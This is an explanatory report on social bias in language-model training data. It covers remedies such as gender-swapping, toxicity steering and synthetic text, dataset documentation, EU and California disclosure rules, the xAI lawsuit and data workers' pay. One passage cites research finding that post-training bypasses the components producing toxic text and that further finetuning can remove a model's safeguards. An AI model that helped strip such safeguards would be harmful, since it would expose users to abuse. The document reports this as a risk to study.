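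The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences narrowed for both models and both groups of professions. The comparison with repeated runs was needed because even identical training runs gave slightly different results. But Nadkarni and colleagues stopped training at the next checkpoint, so their experiment does not show whether the improvement would last through trillions more tokens of ordinary text. A developer would probably have to change the text throughout pretraining.

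Swapping can also introduce errors. The midwife's page might describe a man as eight months pregnant, and a biography might give a real person the wrong sex. Even in English, "his" sometimes becomes "her" and sometimes "hers", so Nadkarni and colleagues needed software that analyses grammar. In languages where verbs or adjectives also show gender, more words have to change. Race, class and disability often have no simple words to swap, because writers convey them through names, places and whole descriptions.

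### Testing remedies on small models

Trying every remedy on a large model would be too expensive. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) propose testing them first on BabyLMs, models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Their BabyLM fills in missing words, like the older model BERT. Pretraining it took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

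They first applied six existing debiasing methods to the small model and to BERT, and found that the changes in bias and language ability were very similar, with a correlation of 0.981. This figure is flattering, because the statistic uses whichever weighted combination of bias and ability gives the highest correlation, and there were few methods to compare. They then changed the corpus in several ways and pretrained the small model again:

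| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of each sentence with a gendered word | Clearly lower | Slower to improve, then close to the original |
| Delete toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| Have a language model rewrite toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Have a language model randomly swap references to gender and race | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly higher |

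The best part of the study is its controls. Adding gender-swapped copies made the corpus 59% larger, so the researchers also tried duplicating the same number of random sentences. This hurt language ability as much as adding the swapped copies did, but reduced bias only a little. Deleting random non-toxic sentences hurt language ability as much as deleting toxic ones, but did not reduce bias as much. The reductions in bias therefore came mainly from what the text said, not from the change in corpus size. The experiment with gender-swapped copies gave similar results with four random seeds.

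The bias score is an average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, so it has the faults of both. The small model also cannot hold a conversation, and Trhlik and colleagues say that promising methods still need testing on larger models. A developer can use such models to discard bad ideas with little compute, but they cannot be relied on to predict how a chatbot will behave.

### Rewriting with a language model, and synthetic text

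Trhlik and colleagues suspect that rewriting toxic sentences helped so little because Llama 3.3, the model they used, brought in its own style and biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports more success against toxicity itself. Models trained on its rewritten corpus produced much less toxic text and did about as well on other tasks. But strong rewriting can make text more uniform and weaken its tone, sarcasm and emotional force. This would be a serious loss in testimony about abuse or a community's jokes about itself.

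Some developers generate new text for languages or groups that the training data barely covers. If the generating model has little information about Hausa speakers, it will probably write fluent Hausa that doesn't reflect their lives. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) mentions a model for a specific culture whose finetuning data was more than half synthetic. The paper proposes mixing biased synthetic text with unbiased real text in controlled proportions to measure how much bias a model picks up.

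Bias can grow when models learn from their own output. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained models on synthetic text based on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They found that bias can increase before strong signs of model collapse appear. Model collapse is a general decline in quality that such repeated training can cause, so a developer who monitors only quality could notice the increase in bias too late.

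*BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates pretraining text for Indian languages, measures how strongly words are associated with religions, castes and races in the source text and in the synthetic text based on it. If an association is stronger in the synthetic text, the generator has probably amplified it. Other projects could copy this check, but it cannot detect what is missing from both texts, so people from the community still have to read some of the output.

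### Correcting the model later

The alternative is to leave most of the unpleasant text in the corpus and teach the model not to imitate it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that some toxic text in pretraining can even make this easier. They trained two versions of OLMo-1B on each of several data mixtures. Every mixture contained the same amount of C4, and text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

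One of their corrections, called steering, works as follows:

1. Give the model texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and record its activations.
2. For each attention head (a small component that combines information from different words), train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart.
3. Choose the 30 heads where this works best.
4. While the model writes, shift the activations of those heads away from the toxic direction.

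Steering can damage other abilities if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something else. Li and colleagues measure this overlap, or entanglement, as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1 that represents one feature. A value near 0 means that changing feature i leaves the others alone, and a value near 1 means that it also changes at least one of them. In a tiny artificial model, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it. They argue that a model which sees very little abuse has a similarly muddled idea of toxicity.

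The table shows toxicity on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 social groups, from 0 to 100. It also shows the model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
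| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after every correction it was less toxic. Weak steering gave the best compromise, with far less toxicity and almost no increase in loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity, but raised the loss enough to make the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. When the correction used example answers, training on 4chan data helped only a little. Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of their training data came from 4chan, and the results got worse again above that share.

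This does not mean that developers should add 4chan to their corpora. Li and colleagues compared C4, which had been filtered with a blocklist, with C4 plus extreme abuse. They did not test an ordinary unfiltered crawl, which might contain enough abuse for a model to learn the concept. Their models were small, and they measured toxicity, not stereotypes or unequal treatment of dialects. The Perspective API again scored the output, so its errors on dialect and identity terms affect these results too.

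A simpler late correction is to generate several answers and return the least toxic. This can harm particular groups without affecting the average loss. Welbl and colleagues show that if the filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / n

For a 500-token text and ε = 0.01, that is only 0.009. A filter could therefore block 99% of the texts about female actors and barely affect the loss. To find such a problem, a developer has to count the blocked answers for each group.

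### Early or late?

Those who favour acting during pretraining argue that a model learns stereotypes early and keeps them. Yahia and colleagues found this pattern in several model families and hope their results will encourage more work on debiasing during training. Longpre and colleagues also conclude that later finetuning cannot easily erase the effects of pretraining data. The pronoun experiments show that changing the training text changes the bias.

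The evidence that bias persists through post-training comes mostly from ordinary post-training, which aims at helpful answers and may contain few examples about the bias in question. It does not prove that post-training aimed at a particular stereotype would fail to remove it. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that targeted correction can work very well, at least for toxicity.

Late corrections may be easier to undo, however. Li and colleagues cite research in which post-training bypassed, rather than removed, the parts of a model that produce toxic text. They also cite work in which further finetuning removed a model's safeguards even when nobody meant it to. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can finetune. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can test every new version and repeat the correction.

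An experiment that tested early and late remedies in combination could settle much of this. Researchers could pretrain small language models on four versions of a corpus: unchanged, filtered, rewritten, and with added text from an underrepresented group. They would make two copies of each model, give one ordinary post-training and the other post-training aimed at the bias, and test both with direct questions and with prompts in dialect. They would then finetune every model on harmless, unrelated text and repeat the tests. If the model with the unchanged corpus and targeted post-training did as well as the others, even after finetuning, there would be little reason to alter the corpus for that bias.

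Such an experiment is affordable. Li and colleagues trained each model in under 12 hours on 16 processors, which is at most 192 processor-hours. Training models on four corpora, with three random seeds each, would take about 2,300 processor-hours, or roughly $7,000 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of post-training and testing. The result might not hold for the largest models, but it would be better evidence than a comparison of studies that used different models, corpora and tests.

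Until someone does this, the best remedy depends on the kind of bias. The choices below are starting points, and a developer should try each on a small model first:

| Corpus bias | First remedy to try | Side effect to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text in a language or dialect | Recover wrongly rejected pages and collect more, then repeat the text up to 15–20 times | Worse prediction of new text in that language, copied passages, weaker performance in other languages |
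| Text with the wrong language label, or unusable text | Remove it after speakers have checked a sample | Too little text left to train on |
| A group missing from accounts of its own life | Add text by its members, not synthetic text | Too much influence for a few writers |
| Gender stereotypes about jobs | Swap gendered words in some documents throughout pretraining | False statements about real people, overshooting into the opposite bias |
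| Abuse of social groups | Keep enough for the model to recognise it, and correct the model in post-training | Worse predictions for dialects and text about minorities, return of abuse after finetuning |
| One side supplying most of the text on a dispute | Add independent sources and limit the share of any one publisher | Lost coverage of subjects that only that publisher reports |
| Propaganda from known networks of sites | Remove the sites | Loss of independent writing in the same language |

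## Documenting a dataset, and what the law makes developers disclose

A developer who has checked a corpus and chosen a remedy knows things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as which filter removed most of a dialect. Documentation shares some of this knowledge with people who reuse the data, buy the model or regulate it. Documentation was voluntary until recently. The European Union has required developers to publish some information about training data since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026, but neither requires them to publish anything about social bias.

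### Datasheets and data statements

*Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018 by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, borrows an idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. The paper lists several dozen questions for the makers of a dataset, covering why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should and should not use it for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues wanted makers to read the questions before collecting any data, because some answers are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

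*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, from the same year, proposed a form specifically for text and speech datasets that focuses on whose language they contain. The dataset's makers describe the writers or speakers, including their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class, and do the same for the people who labelled the data. They also explain how they chose the texts and the situation in which people produced them. A system trained on one group's language may work badly for another group, and a buyer can foresee this only by knowing whose language was used.

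Only some of the questions in the two forms help a reader judge bias, and a short answer to any of them can be true but useless. The answers below are invented:

| Question | Form | Useless answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dataset a representative sample of a larger set? | Datasheet | "No" | A comparison with the crawl before filtering, by language and topic |
| Which groups of people does it identify, and in what proportions? | Datasheet | "None labelled" | Counts for each group, with the word lists or classifiers behind them and their error rates |
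| Did the makers keep the raw data? | Datasheet | "Yes" | A random sample of rejected pages that others can read |
| Which varieties of a language does it contain? | Data statement | "English" | Estimated shares of national varieties and dialects |
| Who labelled the data? | Data statement | "Crowd workers" | Their number and backgrounds, and whether they speak the dialects they rated |

A data statement for the midwife's website in Kano would be easy to write. It would describe one midwife and hundreds of readers, mostly women from the city, who write informal Hausa mixed with Nigerian English. A developer planning a health chatbot would learn a lot from it. But nobody can write such statements for 10 billion pages, and for nearly every page in a crawl, the developer doesn't know who wrote it.

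Developers documenting a web corpus have to rely on measurements more than descriptions. After examining C4, Dodge and colleagues recommended three levels of documentation: where and when the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters excluded. Developers most often leave out the third level.

### How fully people fill in the forms

Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of datasets, suggests a standard layout for the page describing each one. One section, on considerations for using the data, covers social impact, known biases and other limitations. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, from 2024, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 of these pages. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had pages with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations held only 2.1% of all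 the text, less than any other section, while descriptions of the datasets and their structure made up nearly 70%.

Popular datasets often come from organisations with staff to write documentation, so the gap between popular and unpopular datasets doesn't show that good documentation attracts users. The 2.1% is also a crude measure, since two sentences can be enough to warn of a serious bias. Still, it suggests that makers mostly explain how to load a dataset and put little effort into explaining whom it might harm.

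Requiring documentation doesn't fully solve this. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks people who submit datasets to document them. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, also from 2024, by Eshta Bhardwaj and colleagues, used standards from libraries and archives to assess 60 datasets that the conference published between 2021 and 2023. It found that the documentation of environmental footprint, ethical considerations and data management most needed improvement. These datasets had gone through review, so documentation elsewhere may well be worse.

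Both studies cover datasets that people chose to release. The corpora behind most commercial chatbots have no public page, so no one can learn much about them from voluntary forms.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that can do many tasks and that other companies build into their products. They must prepare three accounts of their training data for different readers. A separate duty applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants:

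| Duty | Who can see the result | What it requires on bias | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Anyone | Nothing | August 2025 |
| Technical file, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Regulators, on request | Methods to detect identifiable biases, "where applicable" | August 2025 |
| Information for companies building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Those companies | Nothing, though it covers where the data came from and how the provider curated them | August 2025 |
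| Data governance for high-risk systems, Article 10 | Regulators | An examination for possible biases, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them | December 2027 |

Regulators learn about bias checks on general-purpose models only from the technical file, which can leave out a lot. It has to cover the methods but not the results, so a provider could report that it counts pronouns without giving the counts. The words "where applicable" also allow a provider to report very little. Providers of open models don't have to prepare the file unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify for that exemption, they must release the weights but can keep the training data secret. They still have to publish the summary.

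The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, only nine days after the European Commission released the form for the training-data summary. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

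The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on the models.

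In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the Commission asked developers about cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of models in use. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. None of the questions that have become public are about social bias. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not answering. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules themselves.

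### The duty to examine data for bias

Article 10 comes much closer to requiring an audit. The provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take suitable measures against those biases. The data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on. Regulators can demand access to the datasets themselves, a power no rule gives them for an ordinary chatbot.

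This duty was to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts or toys, it now starts in August 2028. For at least another year, therefore, the AI Act won't require the maker of a recruitment tool to look for bias in its data, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers who use the tool.

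Even in 2028 it may be unclear how far back the duty reaches. Suppose a small company in Lyon finetunes a large language model on 50,000 old job applications. It can check whether the applications favour men, but it can't inspect the trillions of tokens the model was first trained on, from which it learned about jobs such as nursing and engineering. The model's provider must tell the company where those data came from and how it curated them, but not which biases it found. The company would have to rely on testing the finished tool, including with applications written in different dialects.

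### Reading one summary: Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows what a leading developer now publishes. Anthropic completed it on 23 July 2026, the day it released the model in the EU:

| Subject | What Anthropic discloses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, the highest of three bands | Whether it is 11 trillion or 100 trillion |
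| Languages | A diverse range, with examples from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton | The share of any language, and whether Hausa is among them |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | Which crawls, and how Anthropic filtered them |
| Anthropic's own crawler | Its name (ClaudeBot), its dates (March 2024 to July 2026) and some kinds of site it visited | Which sites supplied the most text |
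| Data from other companies | Licensed and other private datasets, covering "diverse domains" | The suppliers and the subjects |
| User data | Chats and coding sessions from users who allow it or send feedback | Which users these are, and how much they contribute |
| Synthetic data | Text and images, some from unreleased Anthropic models | How much there is, and whether anyone compared its biases with those of real text |
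| Illegal content | Removal by "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" | How much legal text these methods also removed |

Anthropic also reports over a billion images and some text from physical documents. Its disclosure includes nothing on social bias, such as stereotypes or the treatment of dialects. The form has no question on the subject, so the omission doesn't breach the law or show that the company failed to check. The form ends with an optional field for other information about data processing, where a provider could describe such checks, but Anthropic entered "Not applicable" there.

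The summary reveals little about representation. Suppose one corpus of 20 trillion tokens is 95% English and has no Hausa, while another of the same size is 45% English and has 20 billion tokens of Hausa that native speakers have checked. Anthropic's answers would be equally true of both, although models trained on them would probably treat the midwife's readers very differently.

The midwife can't learn much from the summary either. Anyone can look up whether Common Crawl has stored a particular address, but Anthropic doesn't specify which crawls it used, and even if it did, a filter might have removed the page. The most practical detail for a website owner is the crawler's name, which lets the owner block it.

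### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them on transparency and usefulness. Transparency covers how clear, complete and detailed a summary is. Usefulness covers whether people can act on it, for example by finding out if a developer used their work. Neither grade measures bias, so even an A+ doesn't mean anyone checked the data for stereotypes.

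AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, of which the group has graded 64, and another 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could find none. Claude Opus 5 gets a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The table combines the group's lists for some of the providers:

| Provider | Summaries found | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
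| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 20 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

Surprisingly, AIAL found no summary from IBM, which received full marks for training data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It also found none for two models from Writer, which scored above average in that index. These companies may have published similar information elsewhere, or AIAL may have missed their summaries. A company can be open about its data without filing the required form, or can file the form and disclose almost nothing.

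The count of missing summaries could be too high or too low, and AIAL calls its analysis preliminary. A provider can cover several similar models with one summary, as Google does, so some of Google's 14 may not need their own. But the list has no models from Alibaba or Baidu, though in August AIAL named both among the Chinese companies with recent models and no summary.

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the most common faults in the public summaries. They were very hard to find, and OpenAI's was on a general help page instead of with the model's documentation. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without specifying a version. The form requires providers to list the main domains they crawled, but none had named any websites. Some wrote that they "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which doesn't tell a reader whether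 they did.

Enforcement seems to have made more companies publish summaries. In March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had only five summaries to review, none of them from OpenAI, Google or xAI. AIAL had found 39 by 7 August, five days after fines became possible, and its count has since doubled. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider on AIAL's list in August, but the list now includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Part of the increase comes from new models and from summaries that AIAL had overlooked. Twelve of the 16 summaries it has yet to grade are Microsoft's, and several of those are for old and small models.

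Quality has improved much less. In August, AIAL reported average grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 27 have D+ or lower for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small teams such as the Swiss AI Initiative have written excellent summaries, so well-funded companies could too. They are right that the work is manageable. But unlike an open project that has already released its data, a company with a secret corpus may lose an advantage or attract a lawsuit by describing it.

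### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, even for free, to post a "high-level summary" of its training data on their website. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the twelve topics the summary must cover, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, the kinds of data in them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and whether and why the developer cleaned them.

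Under the last topic, a developer could choose to explain that it had filtered out abuse or added text in a neglected language, which would reveal something about bias. But Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the statute doesn't require developers to report on bias or on measures against it. It also doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. OpenAI groups all its sources into a few broad kinds, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

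Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a brief summary of its own, which it said did not reveal any trade secrets. In January it asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three arguments:

- Information about its datasets is a trade secret, so forcing the company to publish it takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
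- The law compels the company to speak, which violates the First Amendment. It doesn't even help consumers, who care how well a model performs and not about technical details of its data.
- The law is too vague, because it doesn't make clear which datasets it covers or how much detail developers must give.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. On trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. On vagueness, he noted that the company had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

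The free speech argument came closest to succeeding. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, here information that helps people decide whether to buy or use a product. The government can regulate commercial speech more easily than other speech, but it must still show that the rule serves an important purpose and doesn't go further than necessary. Bernal thought at least some consumers could probably use the information, but wanted more evidence on whether California had asked for too much. According to MLex (2026), Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not the likelihood it needed to have the law suspended.

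xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. One judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, so developers still have to comply. The appeal is only about suspending the law, and the lower court has yet to rule on whether it is constitutional.

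xAI argued that California's real aim was to identify data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and to influence the output of xAI's models. The court's opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), attributes that phrase to a trade union federation that supported the bill, not to any legislator or the law itself. The law contains no question about bias, which made it easier to defend.

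This may discourage California from adding one. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. xAI relies on that ruling. A law that made developers judge how biased their own data are could fail on the same grounds, because people disagree about what counts as bias. It would be easier to defend a requirement to report only counts, such as the share of documents in each language, because these are plain facts.

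### Disclosure and trade secrets

xAI's concern about competitors is reasonable as far as sources are concerned. Developers spend a lot of money finding good data that their rivals don't have, and a detailed list could save a rival that work. The company told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could help others decide what to collect. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries under AB 2013 without suing. If California accepts summaries as general as theirs, Sokhansanj argues, xAI will find it hard to claim that complying would expose its secrets.

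That answer also weakens the case for the law. California tells the court that the summaries are high-level and reveal no secrets, and that they help people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. A summary as general as OpenAI's reveals no secrets, but it gives little help with either task. Nobody can use it to predict whether a model will understand Hausa or treat an African American job applicant fairly.

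Supporters of the law compare it to an ingredient label. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about the institute's brief in the case, argues that large companies control nearly all information about how their models work, and that users need some of it to make decisions as consumers and citizens. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who also filed a brief supporting California, warn in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that a victory for xAI would show others how to attack AI transparency laws elsewhere, such as New York's RAISE Act. That is a good reason to care about the outcome even if AB 2013 itself achieves little.

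Their main example, however, supports a law that gives outsiders access to the data itself. They mention the child sexual abuse material that outside researchers found in a well-known image dataset, apparently LAION-5B, which the researchers could not have found without access to the dataset. A summary under AB 2013 would have described the dataset as links to web images with captions, giving readers no reason to suspect that it contained such material.

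The trade-secret argument is also much weaker for facts about bias than for facts about sources. Meta's pronoun counts for Llama 2, for example, didn't help anyone rebuild the corpus. Nor would the share of pages that a filter removed from each dialect, or the accuracy of the language labels in a sample. Rivals could infer more about a company's plans from the share of each language, but they can already learn much of that by testing its model. A law could require these few numbers with little harm to competition, and readers would learn more about bias from them than from a list of suppliers.

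### The reasons behind a dataset

Another objection is that even a complete list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain the choices behind it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that outsiders can contest a decision only if they know how and why someone made it. They don't know, for instance, how the crawlers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic select pages. People build datasets through repeated trial and improvisation, but documentation written afterwards makes each step look inevitable.

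This criticism fits the EU form and AB 2013 better than it fits the older voluntary forms. Datasheets begin with the makers' reasons for creating the dataset, and data statements with the reasons for choosing the texts. AB 2013 does require developers to say why they cleaned their data, but a phrase such as "to improve quality" would probably be enough. Developers could keep a log of the filters they tried, what each one removed and why they picked the final settings. Reflection's account of how the Gopher rules nearly removed most of the mathematics from its data shows how informative such a record can be.

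Knowing only the reasons for a decision can also mislead. Anyone who knew only that C4's makers wanted to keep out pornography would probably have approved of their blocklist. The harm became visible only when Dodge and colleagues looked at the pages it rejected. Orr's proposal therefore needs to come with data about the results of each decision if it is to be used for finding bias.

### From summaries to access

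*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the aims of disclosure laws with the information each aim requires. A description of the data's sources and cleaning is enough to show that a developer took some steps to improve quality. Someone checking whether a particular page is in the corpus needs to be able to search it. An auditor judging whether a corpus represents a group of people needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Neither the EU's public summary nor AB 2013 provides either of these, which Shen and colleagues call a specification gap.

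They identify two further gaps, in enforcement and in impact. American food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure, illustrate the enforcement gap. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this random testing. Training data are harder to check than vitamin content. A model may have been trained on a text without ever reproducing it, so an outsider can't confirm a summary of the data by prompting the model.

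California's disclosure law is harder to enforce than the EU's. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it, so the state's attorney general would probably have to sue under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue, which would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Courts in California could count many violations by one company, but the total seems unlikely to reach a comparable figure.

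Disclosure laws may have little impact if companies publish what is required without changing anything and the public doesn't use the information. It is too early to tell, since most of the EU summaries are only a few months old. There is also a limit to what better data could achieve. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

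Giving a regulator or a vetted auditor a random sample of the training data would avoid many of these problems. Suppose a developer trained on 10 billion pages and an auditor received 30,000 of them. If none were in Hausa, the language would probably make up less than one page in 10,000 of the full dataset. Software could sort the sample by language within minutes, and people could read the pages in the languages and dialects they know. The auditor would also need a sample of the pages the filters rejected, to find out whether the filters had removed the Hausa or it was missing from the start.

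Such a sample shouldn't be public. A website that supplied 1% of the corpus would appear in the sample about 300 times, so a rival could estimate the company's main sources quite accurately. The sample would also contain personal information and copyrighted text. The auditor would have to draw the pages, or at least control the random selection, because a company that picked them could leave out the worst ones.

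## Why the work is neglected

Reading a random sample of 30,000 pages at a minute each would take one person about three months of full-time work. Most checking of training data is similarly slow and repetitive, with little to show for it.

An engineer cleaning a corpus reads a few hundred pages, notices a fault, writes a rule to remove it, and then reads what the rule removed. Suppose the rule drops every page with fewer than five sentences. The rejected pages are mostly menus and error messages, but they include some of the midwife's short answers from Kano. The engineer lowers the limit, finds more error messages among the accepted pages, and tries again.

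Handling duplicates takes similar judgement. A cookie notice that appears on 40,000 sites is worthless, but a leaflet about bleeding in pregnancy that 40 clinics have copied is worth keeping once, and someone has to find the most complete copy. Other people label pages by hand to give a classifier examples to learn from. Someone should also record each rule, its settings and the reason for them, because the next engineer can't work these out from the finished corpus.

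### Who does it, and for what pay

Engineers write the rules, often in very small teams. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 people who had made widely used datasets, including C4, LAION-5B and Common Crawl. When the interviews took place in 2022, only one person at Common Crawl had the technical skills to collect and prepare its archive. That engineer described choosing quick tasks and putting more effort into improving future crawls than past ones. Nine people at Google worked on T5, the language model for which the company made C4, but one of them said that "none of us was the dataset person".

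Volunteers do some of the reading. For example, 51 volunteers checked multilingual web text for Kreutzer and colleagues. Contract workers do much of the labelling, and many of them live in Kenya. Sama, a company that labels data for technology firms, had over 3,000 workers there in 2025. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that rates employers, reports that Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month in August 2025. That is about $1.20 an hour for a 45-hour week.

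Fairwork gave Sama 3 points out of 10. Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years, and its calculation of a living wage left out food for workers' dependants. Sama did not approve a survey of all its staff, so Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, researchers and a public call. Their complaints may not be typical, but Fairwork's findings about the salary floor and the lack of permanent contracts don't depend on them.

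*Life After Meta* (2026), a later WageIndicator survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, found similar pay. Women reported earning an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main employer or platform in the previous month, and men 26,107 (about $200). Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. The sample was small, and widespread job losses at the time may have affected the answers about stress.

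Customers can pay far more than the workers receive. CBS News saw documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, while the workers got about $2 an hour. Sama said the workers' pay was fair for the region. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires its suppliers to pay labellers at least $16 an hour. At the top of the market, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour, which is more than Sama's minimum monthly pay of about $240.

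Very little of this contract work involves cleaning web text. A worker profiled by Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, spent eight hours a day describing pornographic videos, then worked a second job chatting with lonely people under invented identities. Others label photographs or rate chatbots' answers. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* notes that little data exists on what these workers earn, and there seem to be no figures for people who check pretraining text for bias.

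Language models and small classifiers trained to imitate them now do much of the page-by-page scoring of pretraining text, at a tiny fraction of what human readers would cost. People mainly write the scoring guide and check some of the results.

Automation is also spreading in post-training, sometimes without the customer's knowledge. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several subcontractors, leaving the people at the end of the chain with 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% of such a delivery is labelled carefully, and the other 95% is padding, which often includes synthetic data.

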